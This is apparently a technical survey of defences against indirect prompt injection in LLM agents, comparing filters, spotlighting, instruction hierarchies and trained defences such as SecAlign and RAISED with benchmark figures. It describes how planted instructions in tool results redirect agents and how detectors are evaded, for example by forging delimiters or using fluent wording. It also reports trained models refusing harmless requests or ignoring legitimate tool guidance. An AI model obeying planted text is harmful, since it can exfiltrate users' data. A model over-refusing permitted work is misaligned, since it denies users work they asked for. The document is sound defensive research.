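Meta has changed its answer to this question. Its Prompt Guard is a small, openly released classifier for prompt attacks, and the first version had separate labels for jailbreaks and injections. Its model card, *Prompt Guard 86M*, advised developers to filter third-party content on both labels, on the assumption that such content would contain nothing "prompt-like". *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), which covers the security risks of Meta's Llama 3 models, recommended the classifier particularly for third-party content.

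*PromptShield* (2025), a paper on detecting injections, reports that in manual tests Prompt Guard classified even "hello!" as an injection. Meta dropped the injection label in Prompt Guard 2. Its model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, says that trying to detect all text that might make a model follow instructions unintentionally was too broad an aim to be useful. The new version labels a text malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is harmful or likely to work.

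This definition excludes most manuals and meeting invitations, but it also excludes planted requests that read like routine steps and don't mention earlier instructions.

### The Prompt Guard 2 procedure

Prompt Guard 2 has 86 million parameters and is based on mDeBERTa, a multilingual text model from Microsoft. Meta trained it on ordinary web text, normal prompts, known attacks, and attacks that Meta generated or collected while testing earlier versions. The model gives each piece of text a score, which the application turns into the label "benign" or "malicious".

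Dhouib and colleagues describe how they used it in an agent, following an implementation from AgentDyn, a benchmark for agents:

1. The model calls a tool, and the application runs the tool and collects the result.
2. Before adding the result to the model's input, the application gives it to the classifier separately from the other tool results.
3. If the safety score is 0.5 or higher, the application passes the result on unchanged.
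4. If the score is lower, the application replaces the whole result with a notice that it omitted the data because it detected a prompt injection.
5. The model continues the task with the notice in place of the result.

Blocking an entire tool result keeps the suspicious text from the model, but also everything else in the result. If a mail tool returns ten emails as one result, a single hostile email causes the other nine to be blocked too, so the assistant can report the problem but can't summarise the inbox. An attacker who can't make the assistant obey can therefore still stop it from reading the mail by sending text that the classifier reliably flags.

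Dhouib and colleagues measured the effect using Google's Gemma 4 12B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. They tested the models on AgentDyn and on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office, banking, travel and workplace chat agents. The table shows the share of users' tasks that each agent completed.

| Model and benchmark | No attack, no filter | No attack, with filter | Under attack, no filter | Under attack, with filter |
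|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, AgentDojo | 84.5% | 84.5% | 64.0% | 42.9% |
| Gemma, AgentDyn | 61.7% | 60.0% | 55.5% | 34.1% |
| Nemotron, AgentDojo | 48.5% | 49.5% | 39.9% | 35.2% |
| Nemotron, AgentDyn | 25.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 15.7% |

Without attacks, the filter barely reduced the number of tasks the agents completed. Under attack, the agents completed fewer tasks with the filter than without it, most likely because the filter omitted results containing information the tasks required. But it also stopped many attacks, protecting users from harmful actions. That protection is worth some unfinished tasks when the agent can make payments, but not when the worst likely outcome is a slightly slanted summary.

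### Other responses to a flag

Replacing the whole result is only one way to respond.

**Removing a passage.** If the detector can locate the suspicious passage, the application could delete it and keep the rest of the document. A classifier that scores a document in segments of 512 tokens narrows the location to a few hundred words, and some perplexity filters narrow it to about 20 tokens. A cut in the wrong place may leave part of the injected instruction behind or delete something the user needs. The application should mark the gap, because the model may otherwise treat the document as complete.

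**Warning the model.** The application can also pass flagged text to the model with a warning, or with markers such as those used in spotlighting. Shi and colleagues suggest this as an alternative to refusing text that a perplexity filter has flagged. It suits a detector that raises many false alarms, because each one does the user little harm. But the protection depends on the model that the planted text is designed to mislead.

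An assistant can ask the user to approve an action before it happens. In Outlook, Microsoft's Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to approve the text and send it. Microsoft considers such consent very effective against exfiltration and unintended actions, though somewhat inconvenient. It works best when the question is about an action. Most people can say whether they meant to send a certain file to a certain address, but to say whether a long web page contains an injection, they would have to read the page, which is the work they gave the assistant.

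**Stopping the task** after a filter flags planted text prevents any later step from acting on that text, but the user gets nothing. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared several detectors that ended the agent's whole run after a flag. One was GPT-4o, prompted to look for malicious instructions in tool results. With this detector, an agent also running on GPT-4o completed 81% of AgentDojo's tasks without attacks and 21% under attack, compared with 69% under attack with no defence. A perfect detector of this kind would score zero under attack, because it would stop every run in which someone had planted an instruction.

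An application can also report the flag to security staff. Microsoft sends alerts from Prompt Shields to Defender, its security monitoring service, where a company's security team can connect them with other incidents. The team may then discover that the same sender has targeted many people, but an alert alone doesn't protect the user whose assistant has just read the email.

### Methods that examine or change the text

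Prompt Shields, much like Prompt Guard 2, runs a trained classifier on a document or tool result and returns a verdict. Microsoft trains the classifier on known injection techniques in several languages and updates it as new techniques appear. Developers get these updates without retraining anything, but they have less control than with an open model, which they can fine-tune on their own documents.

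A perplexity filter doesn't need examples of attacks. It uses a language model to measure how improbable a text is. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, the perplexity is

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model gives to each token after the ones before it. Ordinary prose has low perplexity. Some automated attack methods produce strings of unrelated tokens, which have very high perplexity, and the filter flags a text whose perplexity exceeds a threshold.

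A short odd string can disappear in the average of a long email. Shi and colleagues therefore also tried scoring a sliding window of $w$ tokens and using the worst window:

$$\max_{j}\; -\frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=j}^{j+w-1}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) > \tau$$

Suppose each ordinary token adds 3 to the sum and each unusual one adds 10. A string of 20 unusual tokens in a 1,000-token email raises the overall average only from 3 to 3.14, but a 20-token window that covers the string averages 10. Shi and colleagues got their best results with windows of that length. The filter caught most attacks that contained strings of unusual tokens and none written in fluent language. Web addresses, computer code and mathematics also have high perplexity, so a threshold that works for email may be wrong for technical documents.

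In paraphrasing, a second model rewrites the retrieved content without judging whether it is hostile, and the main model receives only the new version. This usually removes strings of odd tokens and may stop attacks that depend on exact wording. However, a clearly written instruction can survive, because a faithful paraphrase preserves its meaning. The second model sometimes refuses to rewrite hostile text, which acts as an extra filter, but if its safety rules are stricter than the main model's, it will also refuse harmless text. Shi and colleagues found no loss of quality when Gemini summarised paraphrased emails, but they warn that complicated texts might suffer more. Summarising is also a lenient test, because a summary doesn't need every figure or address to stay exact.

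A simpler filter removes hidden text. Attackers can hide instructions from people by using white text on a white background or non-printing characters. An application can delete those characters, or pass on only the text that a browser would display. This takes little computation and gives the same result every time, but it can also remove hidden image descriptions meant for blind readers and non-printing characters that some writing systems need to display correctly. It does not block visible instructions, and Microsoft points out that even a plain text file can carry an injection.

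Prompted language models can judge retrieved text as well as users' messages. One judge in *PromptShield* receives a short definition of prompt injection and must answer with only a 1 or a 0. Shi and colleagues instead compared the probabilities their judge gave to "yes" and "no". They note that setting a threshold on these probabilities would let a developer choose the false-alarm rate.

The judge's detection rate depends heavily on how its prompt is worded. When Shi and colleagues had Gemini judge its own input, three descriptions of prompt injection gave detection rates ranging from 22.8% to 81.6%. A developer who tests only one prompt could therefore get a misleading impression of the method. The judge is also exposed to the attack, because it is a model that follows instructions and it has to read the hostile text.

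### Planting a test task

Some detectors turn this weakness into a signal. In known-answer detection, the application gives a separate model a trivial task and places the suspicious text after it. If the model fails at the task, the text has probably diverted it. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, asked the model to repeat a secret key, a random string of seven characters, while ignoring the text that followed. The detection rule is

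$$\text{flag } x \quad\text{if}\quad k \notin g(s_d \,\Vert\, x)$$

Here $x$ is the retrieved text, $k$ is the key, $s_d$ is the instruction to repeat the key, and $g$ is the detection model. $\Vert$ means that one text follows the other. The attacker may know how the detector works but can't know the key, so the planted text can't simply supply the right answer.

An ordinary model is not ideal for this job, because it may ignore a planted instruction that the application's main model would follow. It then repeats the key, and the detector passes the attack. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the detection model to be easier to hijack. The training is a game between the detector and a simulated attacker:

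$$\min_{g}\left[\;\underset{\text{attacks}}{\text{mean}}\;\max_{x_c}\Big(-\ell\big(k, g(s_d \Vert x_c)\big) - \alpha\,\ell\big(y_e, f(s_t \Vert x_c)\big)\Big) + \beta\;\underset{\text{clean texts}}{\text{mean}}\;\ell\big(k, g(s_d \Vert x_t)\big)\right]$$

The loss $\ell$ is small when a model's output is close to the stated target. The attacker chooses the contaminated text $x_c$ so that the detection model still repeats the key and the main model $f$ gives the attacker's answer $y_e$ while working on the user's task $s_t$. Training then adjusts the detection model so that it fails to repeat the key on contaminated text but repeats it on clean text $x_t$. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance these aims. Liu and colleagues alternated between improving the attack and retraining the detection model.

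The resulting detector made almost no errors on existing attacks in tests, but it was weaker when the attacker's task was the same as the user's. For example, if an application detects spam, a spammer only needs wording that makes the message look legitimate. Such a message may contain no instruction, so nothing diverts the detection model from repeating the key.

The clean texts in the tests came from datasets of text messages, news, film reviews and similar short passages, most of which contain few instructions. The tests therefore leave open whether a model that is easy to hijack would also follow legitimate instructions, such as those in a manual or a to-do list, and raise a false alarm.

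### Reading the model's activations

Other detectors measure what happens inside the main model as it reads the text. Microsoft's TaskTracker ignores the text of the model's input and output and analyses how the model's activations change when it reads outside content. A large change may mean that the model has drifted from the user's task.

Attention Tracker uses a narrower signal, the model's attention, which is how it weighs earlier tokens when producing the next one. It is based on the idea that a planted instruction draws attention away from the original one, and it turns the resulting pattern into a score. Shi and colleagues tested it on the small open model Gemma 2 9B because running it on Gemini would have cost too much. The scores for hostile and harmless inputs were mostly distinct but overlapped, so no threshold separated them completely.

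These detectors work without a separate model to interpret the text, but they need access to the main model's internals, which developers using a model through a commercial service usually don't have. Zhu and colleagues left Attention Tracker out of their comparison for this reason.

### Checking the proposed action

MELON, the detector that Zhu and colleagues developed, works with rented models because it uses only their outputs. It rests on the observation that when an attack succeeds, the agent's next action depends mainly on the planted text and hardly at all on the user's request:

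$$P(a \mid u, h, o) \approx P(a \mid o)$$

Here $a$ is the next action, $u$ the user's request, $h$ the agent's earlier actions and $o$ the tool results. MELON tests for this by running the model twice at each step: a normal run with the full input, and a masked run with only the tool results and a neutral request to summarise them and carry out any instructions they contain. If both runs propose similar tool calls, the user's request can't have been the reason for the call, and MELON stops the agent before the tool runs.

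In the normal run, the agent may finish the user's task before it starts the attacker's, while in the masked run it starts the attacker's task at once. MELON therefore stores every tool call from the masked runs and compares each new call with all of them. To allow for differences in wording, it converts the calls to embeddings and raises an alarm if the cosine similarity, a standard measure of how close two embeddings are, exceeds 0.8. For emails, it compares only the recipients, since the attacker's message may vary between runs.

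MELON checks the action the agent proposes in the normal run before raising an alarm, even if the masked run has called a tool. Many planted instructions fail in the normal run, and stopping the agent for those would interrupt work that was going well.

When no one was attacking, MELON raised nine false alarms in AgentDojo's 97 tasks with GPT-4o. In all nine, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues argue that such requests are themselves security risks. The warning is fair, but the users did ask for the work, and MELON can't account for that because its masked run leaves out their request.

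It also misses attacks that need no tool. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 successful attacks, and 48 of them worked through the text of the answer, for example by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase.

The paper's title calls the defence "provable". The proof covers a version with many masked runs, each with a different neutral request, and shows that errors become exponentially rarer as the number of runs grows. It assumes that, under attack, the average similarity between the masked runs and the normal run will exceed the threshold. An attacker would try to write text that breaks this assumption, and the proof doesn't rule this out.

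MELON is a borderline case of a filter on retrieved content, because it also needs the action that the model proposes. The User Instruction Classifier that Shi and colleagues tested is not a filter on retrieved content, because it never receives the retrieved text. It is a prompted model that receives only the user's request and the proposed tool call, and judges whether the call is plausible. If the user asked for a summary and the model proposes to send an email, the classifier can detect the mismatch without reading the email in the inbox.

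The user's request gives the classifier a standard for judging whether an instruction is legitimate, which the text alone does not provide. The classifier therefore doesn't have to sort the many instructions in ordinary documents into harmless and hostile ones. It is also harder to manipulate, because planted text can reach it only through the tool call, so an attacker would have to make the main model write a call that also misleads the classifier. It was the strongest of the defences that Shi and colleagues tested in front of Gemini 2.0.

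More context doesn't help every detector, though. When Gemini checked its own input for attacks, it detected more when given the whole prompt than when given the email alone, but far fewer when also given its own response.

Comparing the action with the request is less reliable when the request leaves details of the action open. If a user asks the assistant to forward all work emails to a work account, a planted instruction may change only the address, and forwarding will still look plausible. The check is also likely to flag some legitimate actions. For example, an agent changing a password may appear to have left its task when it opens the inbox to fetch the code that the service requires. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their classifier raises such false alarms. The check also cannot recognise a false summary, because it has no access to the document.

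### Length, delay, languages and images

Prompt Guard 2 can read only 512 tokens at a time, which is less than many web pages contain. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the developer documentation, recommends splitting longer texts into segments and scanning them in parallel. An instruction that crosses the border between two segments is not complete in either, unless the segments overlap. False alarms also add up. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments, and its errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm on a page of 20 segments is

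$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

Each check takes time, and an agent may make dozens of tool calls for one request. According to Meta, Prompt Guard 2 takes about 92 milliseconds to check 512 tokens on an A100, a common data-centre processor, and a smaller version with 22 million parameters takes about 19. An application can avoid some of this delay by starting the main model during the check. It must then hold back the model's answer and tool calls until the check finishes, and discard them if the detector flags the text.

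| Method | Extra computation | Can it run while the main model works? |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | One pass through a small model for each segment | Yes |
| Perplexity filter | Little, if the application can use probabilities that the main model computes anyway | Yes |
| Paraphrasing | A second model rewrites the whole text | No, the main model needs the new version |
| Prompted judge of the text | One call to a language model | Yes |
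| Planted test task | One call to the detection model | Yes |
| Masked second run | About twice as many calls to the main model, plus embeddings | Partly, but the comparison needs the proposed action |
| Activation detector | A calculation on the main model's activations | Only as the main model reads the text |
| Check of the action against the request | One call to a language model | No, it needs the proposed action |

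Filters also vary in the languages they cover. Meta tested Prompt Guard 2 in English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. The smaller version is weaker outside English because its base model had no multilingual training. Developers have less evidence about other languages, although the chatbot's main model may understand them well. When Shi and colleagues translated English attacks on Gemini 2.0 into four languages, most became less effective. Some weak attacks became more effective, with the largest gains in Chinese, which is not on Meta's list.

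A text classifier can't read images, so a model that accepts them may follow instructions in a screenshot that the classifier never examined. Microsoft warns that audio and video carry the same risk. An application can extract the words from an image or recording and scan them, but the extraction may miss something that the main model picks up.

### Screening at indexing or at retrieval

An application that answers questions from a company's files usually indexes them in advance, splitting them into passages and storing these in searchable form. It can screen each document at that point, and one check covers every later search. Because no user is waiting, the developer can use a slow, thorough detector. A person can also review a flagged document before anyone depends on it.

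However, the verdict can go out of date if someone edits the document or the developer updates the detector to recognise a new kind of attack, and the application then has to scan again. The detector also has to judge each document without the user's request, and can't examine the combination of passages that a later search will return.

Screening at retrieval checks the current text with the current detector, but it delays every request. The application has no earlier opportunity to scan a newly arrived email, a live web page or the output of most tools, so it must screen them at this stage. MELON and the User Instruction Classifier also have to run at this stage, because they need an action that the model proposes only after reading the text.

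## Marking untrusted text and instructing the model to distrust it

An email that gets past the filters enters the model's input along with any instructions planted in it. Prompt-level defences leave those instructions in place and change the prompt's wording or layout, so they protect the user only if the model responds to the change as the developer hopes.

### Warnings, worked examples and repetition

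The simplest defence is a sentence in the system prompt telling the model not to follow instructions in the document. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) tried this first in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. Around 60% of their attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded without the warning, and almost as many with it. The warning helped more with an older model, text-davinci-003, but many attacks still worked.

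A developer can also give the model an explicit ranking of sources. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used a system message that ranked itself first, the user's messages second, text in images or audio third and text from tools last. The system message protected GPT-3.5 Turbo much less than training the model on examples of a similar ranking did.

Developers can add a worked example to the prompt, in which a sample document contains a planted instruction and the reply does the user's task but ignores the instruction. Another method, called the sandwich defence, repeats the user's request after the retrieved text, so that the text sits between two copies of the request.

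In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) compared these methods on two small models. In 208 tasks, they ended the data with an added instruction to print a certain word, using three handwritten styles of attack. The table gives the success rate of whichever style worked best.

| Defence | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 75% |
| Warning that malicious users may try to change the instruction | 38% | 78% |
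| Reminder not to follow commands in the data | 35% | 79% |
| Quotation-style marks around the data | 50% | 73% |
| Request repeated after the data | 55% | 38% |
| One worked example | 0.5% | 45% |

Repetition halved the success rate on one model and didn't help on the other. The single example stopped almost all the attacks on Llama 3, possibly because Meta had trained it extensively on multi-turn conversations. A developer therefore can't assume a prompt that works on one model will work on its replacement.

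The result for worked examples may also be too favourable. Hines and colleagues reduced the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 5% with a few examples, but they warn against relying on the figure. Developers can only write examples of attacks they know about, and researchers choose test attacks from the same knowledge, so the examples tend to resemble the test attacks.

### Why position matters

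The retrieved text usually comes after the user's request, which puts the attacker's words closest to the point where the model starts its answer. This seems to help the attacker. When Chen and colleagues varied the position of planted instructions in the data, an undefended Llama 3 8B followed 64.0% of those at the end, 54.7% at the start and 39.5% in the middle.

Repeating the user's request puts it last again. Dhouib and colleagues tested a version for agents that adds the reminder after every tool result, in the user's role. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks in tool results, it cut the attack success rate against Nemotron from 26.7% to 7.0%. But it interfered with ordinary work. With no attack present, Gemma's score on a test of tool use over several turns fell from 57% to 33%. The application repeated the original request each time, which may have drawn the model back to it after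 the user had moved on.

### The three forms of spotlighting

Spotlighting changes the retrieved text and explains the change in the system prompt. Hines and colleagues, who developed it at Microsoft, describe three forms. The table shows each form applied to the sentence "The meeting moved to Tuesday."

| Form | What the model receives | What the system prompt explains |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | `<< The meeting moved to Tuesday. >>` | The document lies between these symbols, and the model must not obey instructions there |
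| Datamarking | `The^meeting^moved^to^Tuesday.` | The document has this character between its words, and the model must take no instructions from it |
| Encoding | `VGhlIG1lZXRpbmcgbW92ZWQgdG8gVHVlc2RheS4=` | The document is in base64, and the model must decode it for the task but take no instructions from it |

Delimiters mark only the start and end of the document. An attacker who learns which symbols the application uses can include them in the planted text and make the document appear to end early. Hines and colleagues advise against delimiting for this reason, although Microsoft now describes a version with randomised delimiters.

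Datamarking repeats a marker throughout the untrusted text, so there is always one nearby, even in the middle of a long email. The marker should be a character that normal documents don't contain. Hines and colleagues suggest one from a range that the Unicode standard reserves for private use, because the application can delete any copies already in the document without losing anything.

The application can also generate a new marker for every request. If it picks $k$ characters at random from a set of $N$, an attacker guesses the marker with probability

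$$\frac{1}{N^{k}}$$

An attacker has a one in 3.2 million chance of guessing a marker made of five characters from a set of 20, and a leaked marker can't be reused because the next request has a new one. Replacing only the spaces with markers would leave text without spaces unmarked, so Hines and colleagues recommend inserting markers at random points between tokens.

Encoding changes the appearance of the text most. If an attacker knows that the application uses a simple letter-substitution cipher, they can prepare text that the cipher turns into readable instructions. Base64, a standard way of writing any data as letters, digits and a few symbols, gives an attacker much less control over how the encoded text will look.

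### The original experiment

Hines and colleagues generated 1,000 documents, each with a planted instruction to reply with only a single keyword. They tested text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, all OpenAI models from 2023 or earlier.

On GPT-3.5 Turbo, delimiters cut the attack success rate by about half. When the task was to summarise the document, datamarking cut the rate from about 50% to 3.1% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and from about 40% to zero on text-davinci-003. When the task was to answer questions about the document, the rates with datamarking were 8.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1.0% for GPT-4 and zero for text-davinci-003. Encoding lowered the rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo the most, to zero for summaries and 1.8% for questions.

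The researchers then tested whether the models could still read the text. On four standard language tests, including reading comprehension and judging the sentiment of film reviews, datamarking didn't lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores. Encoding lowered them severely because the model made decoding mistakes and sometimes invented content. GPT-4 did well on most of the tests with encoded text. Hines and colleagues therefore recommended datamarking as a minimum, and encoding only for the most capable models.

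This trade-off makes the best security figures, which come from encoding on GPT-3.5 Turbo, harder to interpret. A model that can't reliably decode a document will also struggle to decode an attack inside it, so some of the apparent protection may have come from decoding errors.

The test was also easier to pass because an attack counted as successful only if it took over the whole reply. A proper summary that also mentioned the keyword counted as a failed attack. Such a count would miss an agent that summarises the inbox as asked and then forwards it to a stranger. Hines and colleagues report the same trends under a looser count, but all their attacks had the same simple aim and none was adapted to the defence.

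They also say they don't know why spotlighting works, but they guess that it moves the document into a different region of the model's internal representations. Shi and colleagues inserted a marker every eight characters in emails given to Gemini and found that the markers worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger the model to follow an instruction. If so, the protection comes partly from damaging the attacker's wording and may be weaker in languages that the model splits into tokens differently.

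### Why a marker is only a request

Hines and colleagues compare the problem to early telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same line as the caller's voice. Using separate frequencies prevented accidental interference, but people who could reproduce the tones still made free calls. Telephone companies solved this by moving the control signals to a separate channel.

A language model has no separate channel for instructions. The instruction to ignore marked text is itself text, which the model processes together with the rest of the input. Nothing in the program stops the model from following an instruction inside the marked text. Research on role confusion found that ordinary role tags have the same weakness.

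Training can make a model much more likely to ignore instructions inside the marked text. It requires access to the model's weights, so developers who rent a model have to rely on the vendor to do it.

### Training on a ranking of sources

OpenAI's instruction hierarchy ranks system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool results. A model that ignored everything of lower rank would be useless, so Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo both to follow lower-ranked instructions that are compatible with higher-ranked ones and to ignore those that conflict with them.

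In the first kind of training example, the instructions agree. The researchers split a request, such as writing a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed them at different ranks. The model had to produce the answer it would have given to the whole request. In the second kind, a lower-ranked instruction conflicts with a higher-ranked one. The model had to answer as though the lower-ranked instruction were absent, or refuse if it could not proceed. For web searches, a second model learned by trial and error to write instructions that would divert the first. The researchers put these instructions into search results and trained the first model to give its original answer.

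The training improved resistance to system prompt extraction by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks rose by over 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model became more likely to refuse some harmless requests, especially ones worded like jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues expected strong attacks to still succeed.

They also treated every instruction found while browsing or using tools as one to ignore. This rule is reasonable for a chatbot that summarises web pages, but not for an agent that must follow a website's instructions to finish a purchase.

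Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) raises a different objection: the model's trainers fix the ranks and the rules for applying them, although the application's designers know which sources deserve trust. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains a model on five ranks, which would let designers make finer distinctions, but the model's trainers would still set the rules.

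The training also makes the application's mistakes more serious. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a trained model gives more influence to any text with a privileged tag. If a developer pastes a web page into the user's message, the model trusts that page more.

### Structured queries and SecAlign

*StruQ*, short for structured queries (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024), makes the marker hard to forge. The application submits the instruction and the data separately. A program then deletes anything in the data that would turn into one of the special tokens reserved for marking, and uses those tokens to join the two parts. An attacker can still write text that resembles a marker, but can't produce the real one.

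The researchers then fine-tuned two small models, Llama 7B and Mistral 7B, to use the boundary. They left half the training examples unchanged. In the other half, they added an instruction from another example to each one that included data, sometimes after a fake reply that made the first task look finished. The correct response always answered the real instruction. After this training, no handwritten attack succeeded more than 2% of the time, and the models' general usefulness barely changed. However, an automated attack that uses the model's gradients still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral.

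The SecAlign researchers attributed this to a gap in the training. StruQ rewards the right answer but never shows the model the wrong one, and making one answer more likely does little to suppress a particular alternative among the enormous number of possible outputs. SecAlign therefore trains on pairs. For an input $x$ that contains a planted instruction, $y_w$ is the answer to the user's request and $y_l$ is the answer to the planted one. The training minimises

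$$\log\!\Big(1 + e^{-\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)}\Big), \qquad \text{where } \Delta_j = \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ gives the probability of an answer under the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives it under the original model. $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ measure how much more likely training has made each answer, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to these changes. The loss falls as training raises the probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one. This method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), is also a common way to train models on human preferences. SecAlign needs no human judges, because the position of each instruction determines which answer is right.

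The strongest attacks tested on Mistral 7B Instruct succeeded 27% of the time against StruQ and 1% against SecAlign. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the rates were 45% and 8%. Scores on a standard test of general usefulness did not fall.

That test didn't involve agents. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) applied SecAlign to the larger Llama 3.3 70B, and the share of AgentDojo tasks the model completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. SecAlign's training had always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. When an agent starts work, the last instruction is usually the user's request, so the model often ignored it and returned an empty reply.

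The researchers moved about half of the planted instructions to the start of the data and trained the model on its own answers instead of an older model's. With both changes, the model completed 84.5% of the tasks, up from 59.8%. The researchers could not fully explain this rise, which was specific to this model. The attack success rate was 1.9%, compared with 14.7% for the undefended model, though strong adaptive attacks still get through. The training also made the model better at rewriting commands without carrying them out, which it did correctly 78.9% of the time, up from 19.8%.

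Chen and colleagues also tested commercial models by planting instructions in the output of a dummy tool. GPT-5 followed 52.6% of the unrelated extra tasks in one benchmark but 0.2% of the attacks in AgentDojo. This suggests that GPT-5's resistance depends partly on what an instruction asks for, not only on where it comes from.

### RAISED and the October 2026 comparison

Dhouib and colleagues designed RAISED to make an agent resistant while keeping it useful, because earlier training methods had made models reluctant to act on legitimate guidance in tool results. The password change that depends on an emailed code is one of seven harmless tasks they use to illustrate this reluctance. The original Gemma model completed all seven, while a version trained with the improved SecAlign recipe, SecAlign++, completed three. They picked these tasks to show the problem, so the results don't measure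 how common it is.

In RAISED, a frozen copy of the model first generates small tasks with working simulated tools. Many of these tasks can only be finished by following guidance in a tool result, and some of that guidance is designed to resemble an attack. The frozen model solves each task, and the researchers discard any that fail an automatic check. The frozen model then writes planted instructions for some of the tool results without access to the user's request. The final training set has 10,000 solved tasks.

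A second copy, the student, learns from the first, the teacher. This is self-distillation, because both start as the same model. The training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\sum_{i} D_{\text{KL}}\big(q_i \,\Vert\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid h'_i)\big)$$

For each token $i$ that the model wrote in a solved task $\tau$, $q_i$ is the set of probabilities the teacher assigned to possible next tokens when the tool results were clean. The student's probabilities are $p_\theta$, and its input $h'_i$ contains planted instructions about half the time. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. The student so learns to continue as if the planted text were absent, while still using the rest of the tool result.

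The researchers compared RAISED with repeating the request, spotlighting, the Prompt Guard 2 filter and SecAlign++. The table gives the results for Gemma 4 12B. "Completed" is the share of users' tasks that the agent finished.

| Defence | AgentDojo: completed, no attack | AgentDojo: completed under attack | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: completed, no attack | AgentDyn: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
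| None | 84.5% | 64.0% | 39.5% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
| Repetition | 83.5% | 64.4% | 34.1% | 60.0% | 56.1% |
| Spotlighting | 80.4% | 55.8% | 43.9% | 61.7% | 54.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 84.5% | 42.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% | 37.9% |
| SecAlign++ | 77.3% | 74.8% | 1.1% | 45.6% | 1.0% |
| RAISED | 83.5% | 80.5% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 1.6% |

Both trained defences, RAISED and SecAlign++, stopped nearly all the attacks on Gemma, and RAISED preserved more of the agent's usefulness. On Nemotron, RAISED reduced AgentDojo attack success from 11.7% to 0.5%, while SecAlign++ reduced it to 4.0%. Nemotron completed the same share of tasks with either defence when there was no attack. Both models also kept most of their general knowledge, mathematics and coding ability after RAISED training.

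Spotlighting did not help Gemma, but the researchers tested only delimiting, which Hines and colleagues had advised against. It worked much better on a third model, Qwen3.8-27B, where it cut attack success on AgentDojo from 5.8% to 0.9%, the same as RAISED, and the agent completed slightly more tasks. On a model that already resists most attacks, a simple marker may add about as much protection as further training.

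Much of the gap between RAISED and SecAlign++ comes from the training tasks. After Dhouib and colleagues trained Gemma with DPO on RAISED's tasks, it completed 82.2% of AgentDojo's tasks when not under attack, close to RAISED's 83.5%. The attack success rate was the same for both. On AgentDyn, the figures were 55.6% for DPO and 60.0% for RAISED, but both varied by several points between training runs. Teaching an agent when to follow a tool result seems to matter at least as much as the choice of training formula.

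All these attacks were static. The researchers also tried an automated adaptive attack, but in most cases it never found a successful attempt to learn from. They don't count its failure as evidence that RAISED is robust.

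## False alarms and where to set the threshold

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text. The right threshold depends heavily on how rare attacks are, which the usual test scores don't account for.

### One million documents and 100 attacks

Suppose an assistant retrieves one million documents, 100 of which contain an attack. Its detector has a true positive rate (TPR) of 95% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%. It catches 95 attacks, but it also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless documents. That makes about 10,000 alarms, of which 95 are real. The share of alarms that are real is the detector's precision:

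$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

Here $\pi$ is the base rate, the share of all texts that contain an attack. Precision in this example is 0.9%. Catching the five missed attacks would hardly change it, because the false alarms would remain. With an FPR of 0.05% and the same TPR, the detector would raise about 595 alarms, and 16% of them would be real.

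Many test sets consist of roughly equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts. On such a set, the first detector has a precision of 99% and an accuracy of 97%. Researchers often combine precision and TPR in a single score, F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{TPR}}{\text{precision} + \text{TPR}}$$

The detector's F1 is 0.97 on the balanced set and 0.02 on the million documents, although its true and false positive rates are the same in both. Accuracy rises to 99.0% on the million documents, but this is misleading because a detector that never flagged anything would reach 99.99%.

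### What a very low false positive rate costs

The example held the TPR at 95% as the FPR fell, but a stricter threshold normally misses more attacks. *PromptShield* measured this loss by choosing a target FPR and then finding the threshold that produced it. The table applies the paper's results for its own detector, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, to the million documents.

| False positive rate | Attacks caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
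|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.5% | 88 | 5,000 | 1.7% |
| 0.1% | 65 | 1,000 | 6.1% |
| 0.05% | 48 | 500 | 8.7% |

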